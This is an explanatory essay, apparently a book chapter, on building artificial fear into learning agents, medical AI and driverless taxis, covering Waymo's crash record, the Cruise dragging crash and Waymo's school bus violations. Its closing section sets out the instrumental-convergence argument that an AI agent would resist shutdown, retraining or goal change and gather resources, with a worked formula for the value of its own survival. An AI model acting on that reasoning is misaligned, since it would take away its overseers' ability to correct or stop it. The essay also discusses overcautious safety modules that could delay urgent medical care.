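An agent keeps what it has learned after each reset, so it can learn from thousands of its own deaths. A person has to be wary of a cliff before going over it, but a simulated agent can begin by falling off and gradually learn not to. Each fall takes a fraction of a second of computing time in a simulator, whereas the first fall might wreck a real robot. Even after thousands of deaths, an agent doesn't always learn what kills it.

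### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) show in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that a common type of learning agent, the deep Q-network, keeps repeating fatal mistakes it had learned to avoid. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each possible action. It trains on a store of its recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, it stops falling, and its old falls gradually drop out of the store. As the network trains on other experiences, its estimates change until they no longer keep the agent from going over the edge.

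A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the agent's store of experiences along with the fall. Lipton and colleagues compare the agent to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember not to.

Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to show how a learning agent can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves a small distance left or right each turn, with some random error. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes too far right falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to go left above a certain height and right below it. A deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began to move right every time and fell off. The agent had a stake in staying on the hill, since a fall ended its rewards, but it had lost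 the information about where the danger was.

Intrinsic fear adds a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. When a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger list and the earlier states from that episode in a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers of states from each list and learns to score danger states near 1 and safe states near 0. Because catastrophes are rare, the program can keep all the danger states, so the fear model doesn't forget them.

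The fear model's score changes the target that the Q-network learns to predict. Normally, the target for an action is its immediate reward *r* plus the discounted value *V* of the state that follows. With intrinsic fear and a discount factor of 0.99, the target becomes

*r* + 0.99*V* − *λF*.

Here *F* is the fear model's score for the new state, and *λ*, the fear factor, sets how much the score counts. If the action causes a catastrophe, the target is *r* − *λ*. The agent has no action that removes this penalty, unlike Brand's patients, who could switch off their artificial pain.

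The earlier shortcut offers a bonus of 3 and has a 2% chance of ending the episode. Suppose *λ* is 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and the fear model's score averages 0.1 over everything the shortcut can lead to, with death counting as 1. The average penalty is then 4. Together with the expected loss of 2, the total is 6, which exceeds the bonus, so the agent refuses the shortcut. If the Q-network forgets that the shortcut can be fatal, the expected loss of 2 disappears from its estimates, and an ordinary agent would take the shortcut for any bonus. An agent with intrinsic fear would still refuse a bonus of 3, because the penalty of 4 remains.

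The fear model helps partly by overestimating risk, a tendency that resembles human loss aversion. If its average score matched the true risk of 0.02, the penalty would be 0.8 and the total loss 2.8, and the agent would take the shortcut even if it had forgotten nothing. The fear model's training makes overestimation likely because half of its examples are danger states, however rarely the agent is in danger.

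Exaggerated fear can also keep an agent away from something useful. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step. If the best policy spends at most a fraction *ε* of its time in danger states, a perfect fear model with penalty weight *λ* lowers the average reward by at most *λε*. With *λ* at 40 and *ε* at 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.04 per step. With *ε* at 0.05, the limit is 2, which is useless because the agent can't earn more than 1 per step. The method therefore suits tasks where the best policy stays well away from disaster. It guarantees little in motor racing, where the fastest drivers are often close to losing control.

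Lipton and colleagues compared agents with and without intrinsic fear in Adventure Seeker, a pole-balancing task called Cart-Pole, and three Atari video games.

| Environment | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | The agent stopped dying within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or running off the screen | Far better performance |
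| Seaquest | Losing a life to a fish or lack of oxygen | More reward, but a similar death rate |
| Asteroids | Losing a ship in a collision | More reward and fewer deaths |
| Freeway | A car hitting the chicken that the agent controls | The agent learned to cross the road, while the ordinary agent never scored |

In Cart-Pole, the fear model had to detect danger early. When it predicted catastrophes only a short way ahead, some runs went well and others badly. In the bad runs, it signalled danger only in the last five steps, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.5, which the agent could learn from while it still had time to react. Lipton and colleagues therefore set it to predict catastrophes up to 20 steps ahead. They also tried training the Q-network more often on its past catastrophes, but this didn't improve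 on the ordinary agent. The agent seems to learn more from the states leading up to a catastrophe than from the catastrophe itself.

In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more points but did not die less often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a way of playing in which extra points made up for lost lives. They set the fear factor to only 0.5 in the Atari games, so points could easily outweigh fear. This is a little like the Munich taxi drivers, who had about as many accidents even with better brakes.

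### Borrowing fear from human drivers

Lipton's fear model learns only from catastrophes that have happened to the agent. People often become nervous before an accident, and also when no accident follows, so their reactions could warn an agent more often. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, tried to use these reactions to train a simulated car.

When someone is startled or anxious, their body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse at the fingertip weakens. McDuff and Kapoor asked two men and two women, all experienced drivers, to steer a simulated car through a maze and find the exit. Each drove for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. All four said the task was stressful to some degree. In one recording, the driver's pulse began to weaken before the car hit a wall.

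The researchers trained a neural network on the recordings, which contained 101,734 video frames, to predict the strength of the driver's pulse from what the driver saw. It predicted a weaker pulse close to walls and in tight turns. They tested it on the last quarter of each recording, which they had not used for training. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, far below the error from random guessing. The test used the same four people in the same maze, so it is weak evidence of how well the network would predict another driver's pulse somewhere else.

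A second network then learned to drive. Its reward was a mixture of a task reward *r*, such as one for speed, and the predicted pulse strength *p*:

*wr* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

The weight *w* sets how much the task counts. The table uses invented numbers to show how *w* can change the agent's choice.

| Behaviour | Task reward *r* | Pulse *p* | Mixture at *w* = 1 | Mixture at *w* = 0.25 | Mixture at *w* = 0 |
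|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving fast near a wall | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Driving slowly | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | **0.625** | 0.70 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.80** |

Slow driving is the agent's best choice only when its reward combines the task and the pulse. If the reward counts only the task, the agent drives fast. It doesn't drive at all when only the pulse counts, because a driver is calmest in a parked car.

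McDuff and Kapoor tested agents on three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode and took away 10 points. Averaged over ten training runs, agents learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either alone. A weight of about 0.25 on the task reward worked well.

The experiment measured the pulse signal's effect on crashes indirectly, by how long an episode lasted before a collision ended it. When the signal had more weight, episodes became longer earlier in training. But a car can also avoid collisions for a long time by hardly moving, and the agent did this when the task had too little weight. In the distance task, episodes didn't get longer with training, because the car drove faster as well as farther. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the pulse signal makes an agent cautious earlier in training,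 but it doesn't show how many crashes the signal would prevent per mile.

The pulse signal contained more than the distance to the nearest wall. When McDuff and Kapoor replaced it with a reward for keeping away from walls, the agent earned less reward and crashed sooner. The network may have picked up other dangers, such as turning too sharply at speed. They also tried starting with the pulse signal alone and gradually reducing its share, to less than 2% by the 95th episode. Episodes lasted longer than with a constant mixture, probably because the signal was strongest when the agent had learned least about driving.

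The main results used the network trained on one man's pulse, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the others. None of the four drivers was in physical danger, so the network learned from their reactions to danger on a screen. As with the climbers on a top rope, those reactions depend on how dangerous something looks. The maze had only walls and ramps, so the network could not learn how a driver reacts to a child standing near the road.

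### Learning to avoid death without dying

The simulated car received a penalty when it crashed, but real death gives the victim no feedback to learn from. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to avoid death without that feedback. They used a simulated world called Sidewalk, in which the agent has to walk along a sidewalk to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode but brings no penalty. Until the agent finds the goal, it scores 0 wherever it goes, so ending the episode seems no worse than continuing.

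Children can learn to fear something from a parent's warning, without being hurt. As a rough equivalent, the researchers prepared 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the fatal boundary and 38 in which it moved safely. They trained a network with a memory to compare the agent's recent steps with these examples. If the network's confidence that the agent was heading for danger exceeded a threshold, the agent received a penalty. With a lower threshold, the agent receives the penalty for weaker resemblances to the dangerous examples.

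They trained each version five times for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps.

| Agent | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 |
| Older fear signal, always on | 60.8 |
| New signal, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 |
| New signal, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 |
| New signal, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 |

The older fear signal, which reacted to single images and had no threshold, almost halved the length of the agent's life. It subtracted an average of 29.6 points per episode, or about half a point per step. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this penalized the agent for staying alive. The agent could escape the penalty by ending the episode, like the agent in the earlier example that received −1 per step, so a fear signal that never stops can give an agent a reason to die.

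The agent with a threshold of 0.25 had the opposite problem. It tended to avoid anything that resembled an approach to the street, which limited how much it explored. Sanchez and colleagues compare this with generalised anxiety disorder, in which people feel at risk much of the time. One theory is that they remember irrelevant features of a frightening event and later react to those features in safe places.

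This is a loose analogy, and the results fit it only partly. The agent with a threshold of 0.60 survived longest, although the one with a threshold of 0.25 should have if a lower threshold always made the agent more cautious. The researchers suggest that the more fearful agent sometimes ended its episodes early by reaching the goal. The averages are also close enough that the difference could be chance.

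All of these agents did poorly at the task, with an average reward of 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that began with a known good policy. Fear kept some of them alive longer, but they hardly ever reached the goal. The agent with the highest threshold earned the best single score, but on average it died slightly sooner than the agent with no fear signal.

The group developed the idea further in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). A demonstrator now shows the agent a few short sequences and rates each outcome as good or bad. The agent doesn't need to know why the demonstrator acted that way. The researchers keep the reward from these demonstrations smaller than the reward from the environment, so that the agent's own experience can eventually correct a mistaken warning. With 26 demonstrations in Sidewalk,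 the method lengthened the agent's episodes. The researchers hope it will help robots that have only one life to learn in, because a robot could learn about a fatal mistake from someone else. People who can't feel pain learn which events ought to hurt in a similar way.

### Fear of the unfamiliar

A driver may slow down on a strange road without seeing any particular danger. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, give a driving agent a similar reason for caution. Their system, SAGE, looks a few steps ahead and calculates fear as

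*F* = *βc* + (1 − *β*)*u*,

where *c* is the predicted chance of a safety violation, *u* measures how unsure the system is of its prediction, and *β* sets the balance between them. If *F* exceeds a threshold, SAGE hands control to an expert, which may be a person or a more reliable program. It then learns from what the expert does.

The threshold falls when the system's recent predictions have been poor. If *β* is 0.5, the chance of a violation is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.5, then *F* is 0.3. On a familiar road with a threshold of 0.6, the agent keeps driving. On an unfamiliar road where the threshold has dropped to 0.2, it hands over control. Hu and colleagues call the prediction error "curiosity", but unlike the curiosity that drew S.M. to the snakes, it makes the agent more careful.

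Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in simulated traffic, on recorded drives, in scenes with hidden pedestrians and on a small physical robot. They report fewer safety violations than with other methods and about the same success at the driving task. The approach still relies on an expert who can take over in time. It also relies on the system detecting its own uncertainty, so an error made with high confidence would not trigger a handover.

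Other researchers have tried to correct particular faults in artificial fear. *Brain-SAD* (2026) criticises an earlier driving agent, modelled on the amygdala, because its fear depended only on the current situation. Near a crossing, such an agent's fear signal is the same whether it is about to brake or accelerate, so the signal doesn't help it choose between them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) deals with agents that underestimate how dangerous unsafe actions are. It adds a "flashbulb memory" of unsafe states, named after people's vivid memories of shocking events, and penalises the agent more the closer its current state is to one of them. Like Lipton's danger list, this keeps past mistakes influencing the agent's behaviour.

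### A fear module for medical AI

In medicine, the danger is to the patient, not the agent. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), by Andrej and Vladimír Thurzo, proposes a module that would monitor an AI system's decisions and interrupt when serious harm seemed likely. The Thurzos use "fear" as a metaphor and don't suggest the system would feel anything. The module would estimate the risk of harm and its own uncertainty, keep a record of past mistakes, and learn from heavy penalties for harmful actions. If the risk or uncertainty were too high, it would refer the decision to a doctor.

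The main example is an AI assistant advising on surgery for a brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The assistant estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, which is above its limit, and the estimate is uncertain because the patient's anatomy is unusual. It therefore warns the surgeon instead of recommending the operation, but the surgeon can still decide to operate.

The Thurzos acknowledge that they have no data from experiments or clinical trials to show that the module works. When a reviewer asked for a simulation, they replied that this was beyond the scope of their work and added a hypothetical walk-through.

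Even a simple simulation might have revealed a mistake in their formula, which they added after a reviewer complained that the algorithm was unclear. It combines the risk *R*, the expected benefit *B* and the uncertainty *Q*, each with its own weight:

*U* = *w*₁*R* − *w*₂*B* − *w*₃*Q*.

The module refers a decision to a doctor when *U* falls below a threshold. But a higher risk raises *U*, making a referral less likely. Suppose all the weights are 1, the benefit is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.3 and the threshold is −0.5. An operation with a risk of 0.07 has a *U* of −0.73, so the module refers it. An operation with a risk of 0.5 has a *U* of −0.3, so the module lets the AI go ahead. Reversing the signs of *R* and *B* fixes this, so the module can refer the dangerous operation and leave the safer one to the AI.

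A module with the right formula could still do harm by being too cautious. Suppose 7 in 100 emergency patients die if treated immediately, and 30 in 100 die if they have to wait. A module that stops whenever an action carries a risk above 5% would delay the treatment until a doctor approved it. If no doctor were free, up to 23 more patients in every 100 could die. The module has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing.

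The Thurzos recognise this danger. They suggest a higher threshold in emergencies and say that the AI should continue low-risk care while it waits for a doctor. They also warn that an attacker could feed the module false readings to keep it constantly triggered and stop the system from acting, or hide real danger so that it never triggers. These precautions need testing too, because a threshold high enough to prevent harmful delays might also exclude the cases in which a doctor would most want a warning.

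### Who decides what the agent should fear

Someone has to identify the outcomes that an agent with an artificial fear should avoid. Lipton and colleagues need only recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, which is easy when an agent loses a life in a video game. It is much harder when the harm appears late. If an AI system misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year. A danger list that stored the last few decisions before the diagnosis would contain the wrong ones, because the mistake happened long before. Developers who train aversions into language models also have to decide which outcomes to discourage.

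The label also determines whom the fear protects. In Freeway, the agent controls the chicken and loses a life when a car hits it. An agent driving one of the cars would lose nothing by running over the chicken, so if only its own death counted as a catastrophe, it would never learn to fear doing so.

Designers can instead label harm to others as a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns praise for a closer shave and so presses the blade nearer to the customer's skin. If a cut is labeled a catastrophe, the fear model can learn to signal the risk before the robot cuts anyone, even though the robot itself is in no danger.

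The way an episode ends can make an agent protect itself at other people's expense, like the robot sent out for milk. Suppose a car whose expected future reward is 100 must hit either a wall or a pedestrian. Only hitting the wall ends the episode, so the car loses 100 by hitting the wall and nothing by hitting the pedestrian, and it swerves into the pedestrian. If the designer ends the episode after either accident, the car loses 100 both ways and has no reason to prefer the wall. Adding a penalty of 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian gives the car a reason to choose the wall. A stronger fear of the wall would then make the car less safe for the pedestrian unless the designer also raised that penalty.

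## Driverless taxis

Simulated cars can crash thousands of times while they learn, but a driverless taxi has to protect real people from its first day on public roads. A crash can kill its passengers or someone crossing the street, but not the driver, which is a computer program. If drivers were careful only because they could be hurt, these taxis would be among the most dangerous vehicles on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless taxis long enough for them to be compared with human drivers.

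### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company uses police records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever caused it. The taxis had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, with 0.67 per million miles compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about three compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

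| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
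| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A driver who hits a tree may die, whereas one who hits a pedestrian is usually unhurt. If fear for themselves gave people a big advantage over a computer, Waymo should do relatively badly in crashes that endanger the driver. But its reduction relative to human drivers is slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes than for crashes with pedestrians. The single-vehicle figure looks better than it should because an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. However, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and the taxis had no single-vehicle crashes in which one inflated, whereas human drivers would be expected to have had 54. Fear may still make people drive more carefully, but the taxis have other advantages that more than make up for its absence.

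Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Waymo reports that its taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. The reductions have hardly changed since then, while the distance has grown almost fivefold. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. The taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in all of these studies, but it publishes its crash and mileage data so that others can check the main results.

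### How fair the comparison is

Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where its taxis have driven relatively little, and its five cities get almost no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. These limits don't make the comparison unfair, because the human figures come from the same kinds of street, but the results may not hold elsewhere. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly mileage for them.

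Reporting rules differ too. Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, whereas the police never hear about many crashes involving human drivers. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, with no adjustment, so differences in reporting don't explain the result.

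Deaths are too rare to compare separately. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been expected to cause only three or four deaths over the whole distance Waymo drove. A fault that killed someone every few hundred million miles could easily have gone unnoticed.

The figures also don't separate caution from other reasons for crashing less often. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo's software doesn't get drunk or tired, and it monitors every direction at once. It could therefore crash less often than the average driver without being more cautious than a careful driver.

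A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows the difference between reacting quickly and being cautious. A child on her way to school ran into the road from behind a stopped car. Waymo said its taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). She had minor injuries. Waymo's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

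But a car's braking distance rises with the square of its speed. If the taxi had braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. A human driver who had slowed because children were arriving at school might have avoided the crash even with slower reactions. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its taxis to drive near schools at those times.

### Where the taxis' caution comes from

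The software in a driverless car typically detects the objects around it, predicts how they will move and plans what the car should do. The planning software compares possible movements over the next few seconds. It gives each one penalties for things like passing close to a cyclist, driving fast near pedestrians or losing time, and chooses the movement with the lowest total. Companies rarely reveal how they weight these penalties.

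Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of travel and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. Passing a row of parked cars takes 10 seconds at 25 mph and about 17 seconds at 15 mph. If the chance of hitting someone is 1 in 10,000 at the higher speed and 1 in 50,000 at the lower one, the total penalties are 20 and about 19, so the car slows down. If the software predicts chances ten times smaller, the totals are 11 and about 17, so the car goes faster. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian, *O* in the pace model, is the same in both cases, but the car's caution also depends on the predicted risk.

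Designers can also set hard limits, which rule out a movement however much time it would save. For example, Waymo designs its taxis to keep to the speed limit. A car can follow a hard limit without weighing risk against time saved, but it has to recognise when the limit applies.

A driving model can acquire an aversion in training, as distinct from following penalties and limits that engineers program into it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a model to copy human drivers on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and also penalised it for collisions and for leaving the road. In the hardest test situations, it failed 38% less often than a model that had only copied people. The penalties gave it an aversion to crashing without the pulse signals used to train McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car. Waymo hasn't revealed how much its current taxis rely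 on this kind of training.

Testing can keep a careless version of the driving software off the road, though it doesn't make the software more averse to harm. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with their software. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Before releasing a new version, Waymo checks it against published criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the way the service operates.

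Too much caution can also cause crashes. NHTSA investigated taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, because they braked unexpectedly and put the drivers behind them at risk. Cruise recalled its whole fleet and changed the software, and hard braking became less common. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights.

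### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

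| Time in seconds | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the taxi's lane against the signal | It predicts that she will be out of the way, and the taxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | It tracks her and the Nissan but doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking | It predicts that neither will enter the taxi's lane |
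| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | It recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | She is still in front of the taxi | It detects an obstacle, brakes and steers |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | It registers an impact on the side of the taxi |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | It doesn't accept this as a stopping place |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off, reaching 7.7 mph | It fails to recognise her legs, which a camera can see |
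| 5.8 | She is still under the taxi | It detects slipping wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops after dragging her about 20 feet | |

The taxi had detected the woman and tracked her for more than half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would leave its lane, but speeding up left it less time to respond to anything unexpected. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The planner checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the taxi's own path, but it didn't treat a likely collision between the two as a warning.

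Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, with the planner's details blacked out. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. It thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to stop. But by Exponent's own calculation, the taxi could have stopped if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit the woman more than two seconds before that. Koopman's view that the taxi had time to stop is therefore more convincing, at least for a computer, which doesn't need as long as a human to react.

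The taxi's response after the impact is harder to excuse. Its software chose a response based on its estimate of the collision's severity. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified this one as a side impact because the sensors had mostly stopped detecting the woman just beforehand. The response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on.

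The software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it didn't need to recognise the woman as a person to stay still. But it was wrong about where she was.

The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, though it isn't necessarily the safest possible state. Pulling over is usually sensible, because another car might hit a taxi that stops in the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the taxi or in its way. The taxi was least able to detect a person there just after a collision, because its sensors didn't work properly for someone so close to it or underneath it.

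A wait of a few seconds would have let Cruise's remote staff see and hear what had happened before the taxi moved. They had a video and audio link to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a taxi should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. The woman survived with severe injuries.

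The taxi wasn't reckless when it drove on, because its software hadn't detected the woman underneath it, and its rule for pulling over didn't account for the possibility that it had missed someone. The case that Cruise was reckless is stronger. Koopman argues that the company removed the human safety drivers from its taxis too soon, despite many earlier incidents, including some in which taxis got in the way of emergency crews.

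Whether fear would have helped may depend on the kind of fear. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. That driver would mainly have been afraid of hurting someone else. Fear for oneself could have had the opposite effect, since a driver afraid of being hit from behind also wants to get out of traffic. The driver of the Nissan had a body that could be hurt, but hit the woman without braking and then fled. A fear of the unfamiliar, like the signal that makes Hu and colleagues' driving agent hand over control when it is unsure, might have been more useful. The taxi had just lost track of a pedestrian and hit something, which was a good reason to stop and ask for help.

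### What the crash cost Cruise

Cruise had a great deal to lose if its driverless taxis hurt someone, even though the taxis had no fear of injury or death. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide, and its chief executive left. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

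A threat like this gives a company a strong reason to make its cars careful. According to NHTSA, Cruise changed its software and recalled 950 vehicles after the crash. A company can correct a mistake in all its cars after one crash, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

But Cruise lost its permits partly because it didn't tell the authorities about the dragging. Its managers were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. They meant to show officials a video of the whole crash, but connection problems interfered, and they didn't mention the dragging themselves. Koopman thinks this omission mattered more than the crash itself in shutting down the service. A company that fears losing its permits has a reason to prevent harm, but also to keep quiet about it, much as surgeons with published death rates could protect their records by turning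 away very ill patients.

The company's interests may have contributed to the injury. Before the crash, people in San Francisco had complained strongly about Cruise's taxis blocking streets. Koopman suggests that this criticism could have encouraged engineers to make the cars pull over quickly instead of waiting in place. This is a guess about the engineers' motives, but it fits a rule that prioritized clearing the road over checking for an injured person.

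### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's taxis breaking this rule 19 times. In one case, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December covering more than 3,000 vehicles.

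The violations continued after the update. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had counted 23, and Atlanta's had counted nine since May 2025. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, and Austin's was still asking in January. Waymo replied that its taxis passed thousands of school buses safely every week. None of the violations had caused a collision.

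On 12 January, a taxi in Austin appeared to act cautiously when it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered no, and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Like the pilots who fly from the ground, the worker was in no danger, which might explain the wrong answer, but a simple mistake would explain it just as well.

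Later in 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

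In the fault that led to the recall, the taxis often slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its signals were still active. A taxi indifferent to the rule would have had no reason to stop, which suggests that the taxis gave the rule some weight but misjudged when it still applied. A stronger aversion to passing school buses wouldn't have corrected that mistake, though it might have made the taxis wait longer when they were unsure.

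It is easier to argue that Waymo was reckless, because it knew its taxis were still illegally passing stopped school buses and kept them running during school hours. Waymo's defence is that its taxis handle school buses more safely than people do. Crash records can't settle that, because they leave out the times a taxi passed a bus without hitting anyone.

Fear for their own safety does little to stop drivers from passing a stopped bus, since doing so rarely endangers them. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin.

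## Language-model agents that avoid their own death

A driverless taxi avoids wrecking itself only because its engineers programmed or trained it to avoid crashes. Some theorists think a more capable agent would protect itself without being programmed or trained to, because it would work out that it has to keep running to reach its goals. Such an agent would have something to lose by being shut down, even if it had no body and no fear of death.

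### Why almost any goal might favour survival

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including one to protect themselves from harm, unless their designers counteract these drives. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency, which doesn't require emotions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended a similar view with two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

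The usual example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, it will fail if someone switches it off on the way. A robot that understands this has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it places no value on its own existence. By the same reasoning, it also has a reason to gather resources, become more capable and prevent anyone from changing its goal.

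How strong this reason is depends on what would happen without the robot. If reaching the goal is worth *V*, the robot's survival is worth

*V*(*p* − *q*),

where *p* is the chance of reaching the goal if the robot keeps running and *q* is the chance if it stops. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and the robot has a 95% chance of delivering it. If nobody else would fetch it, the robot's survival is worth 9.5. If a second robot would take over and succeed 90% of the time, it is worth only 0.5. Once the coffee has arrived, it is worth nothing. In the pace model, this value is the agent's own stake, *S*, and it comes from a goal instead of from fear.

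Supporters of the argument recognise such exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself so that the other can pursue the goal alone. Bostrom also thinks that the need for self-preservation depends heavily on the final goal, according to a discussion of his work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He considers it more important for an AI to keep its goal unchanged. On that view, an agent might accept being replaced by a successor with the same goal but resist being retrained to have a different one.

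### Natural selection and domestication

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the instrumental argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, and that it works in software as well as in living things. Animals that avoid death tend to leave more offspring, so the instinct spreads. Boudry expects AI systems to acquire such an instinct only if they evolve in the same blind way.

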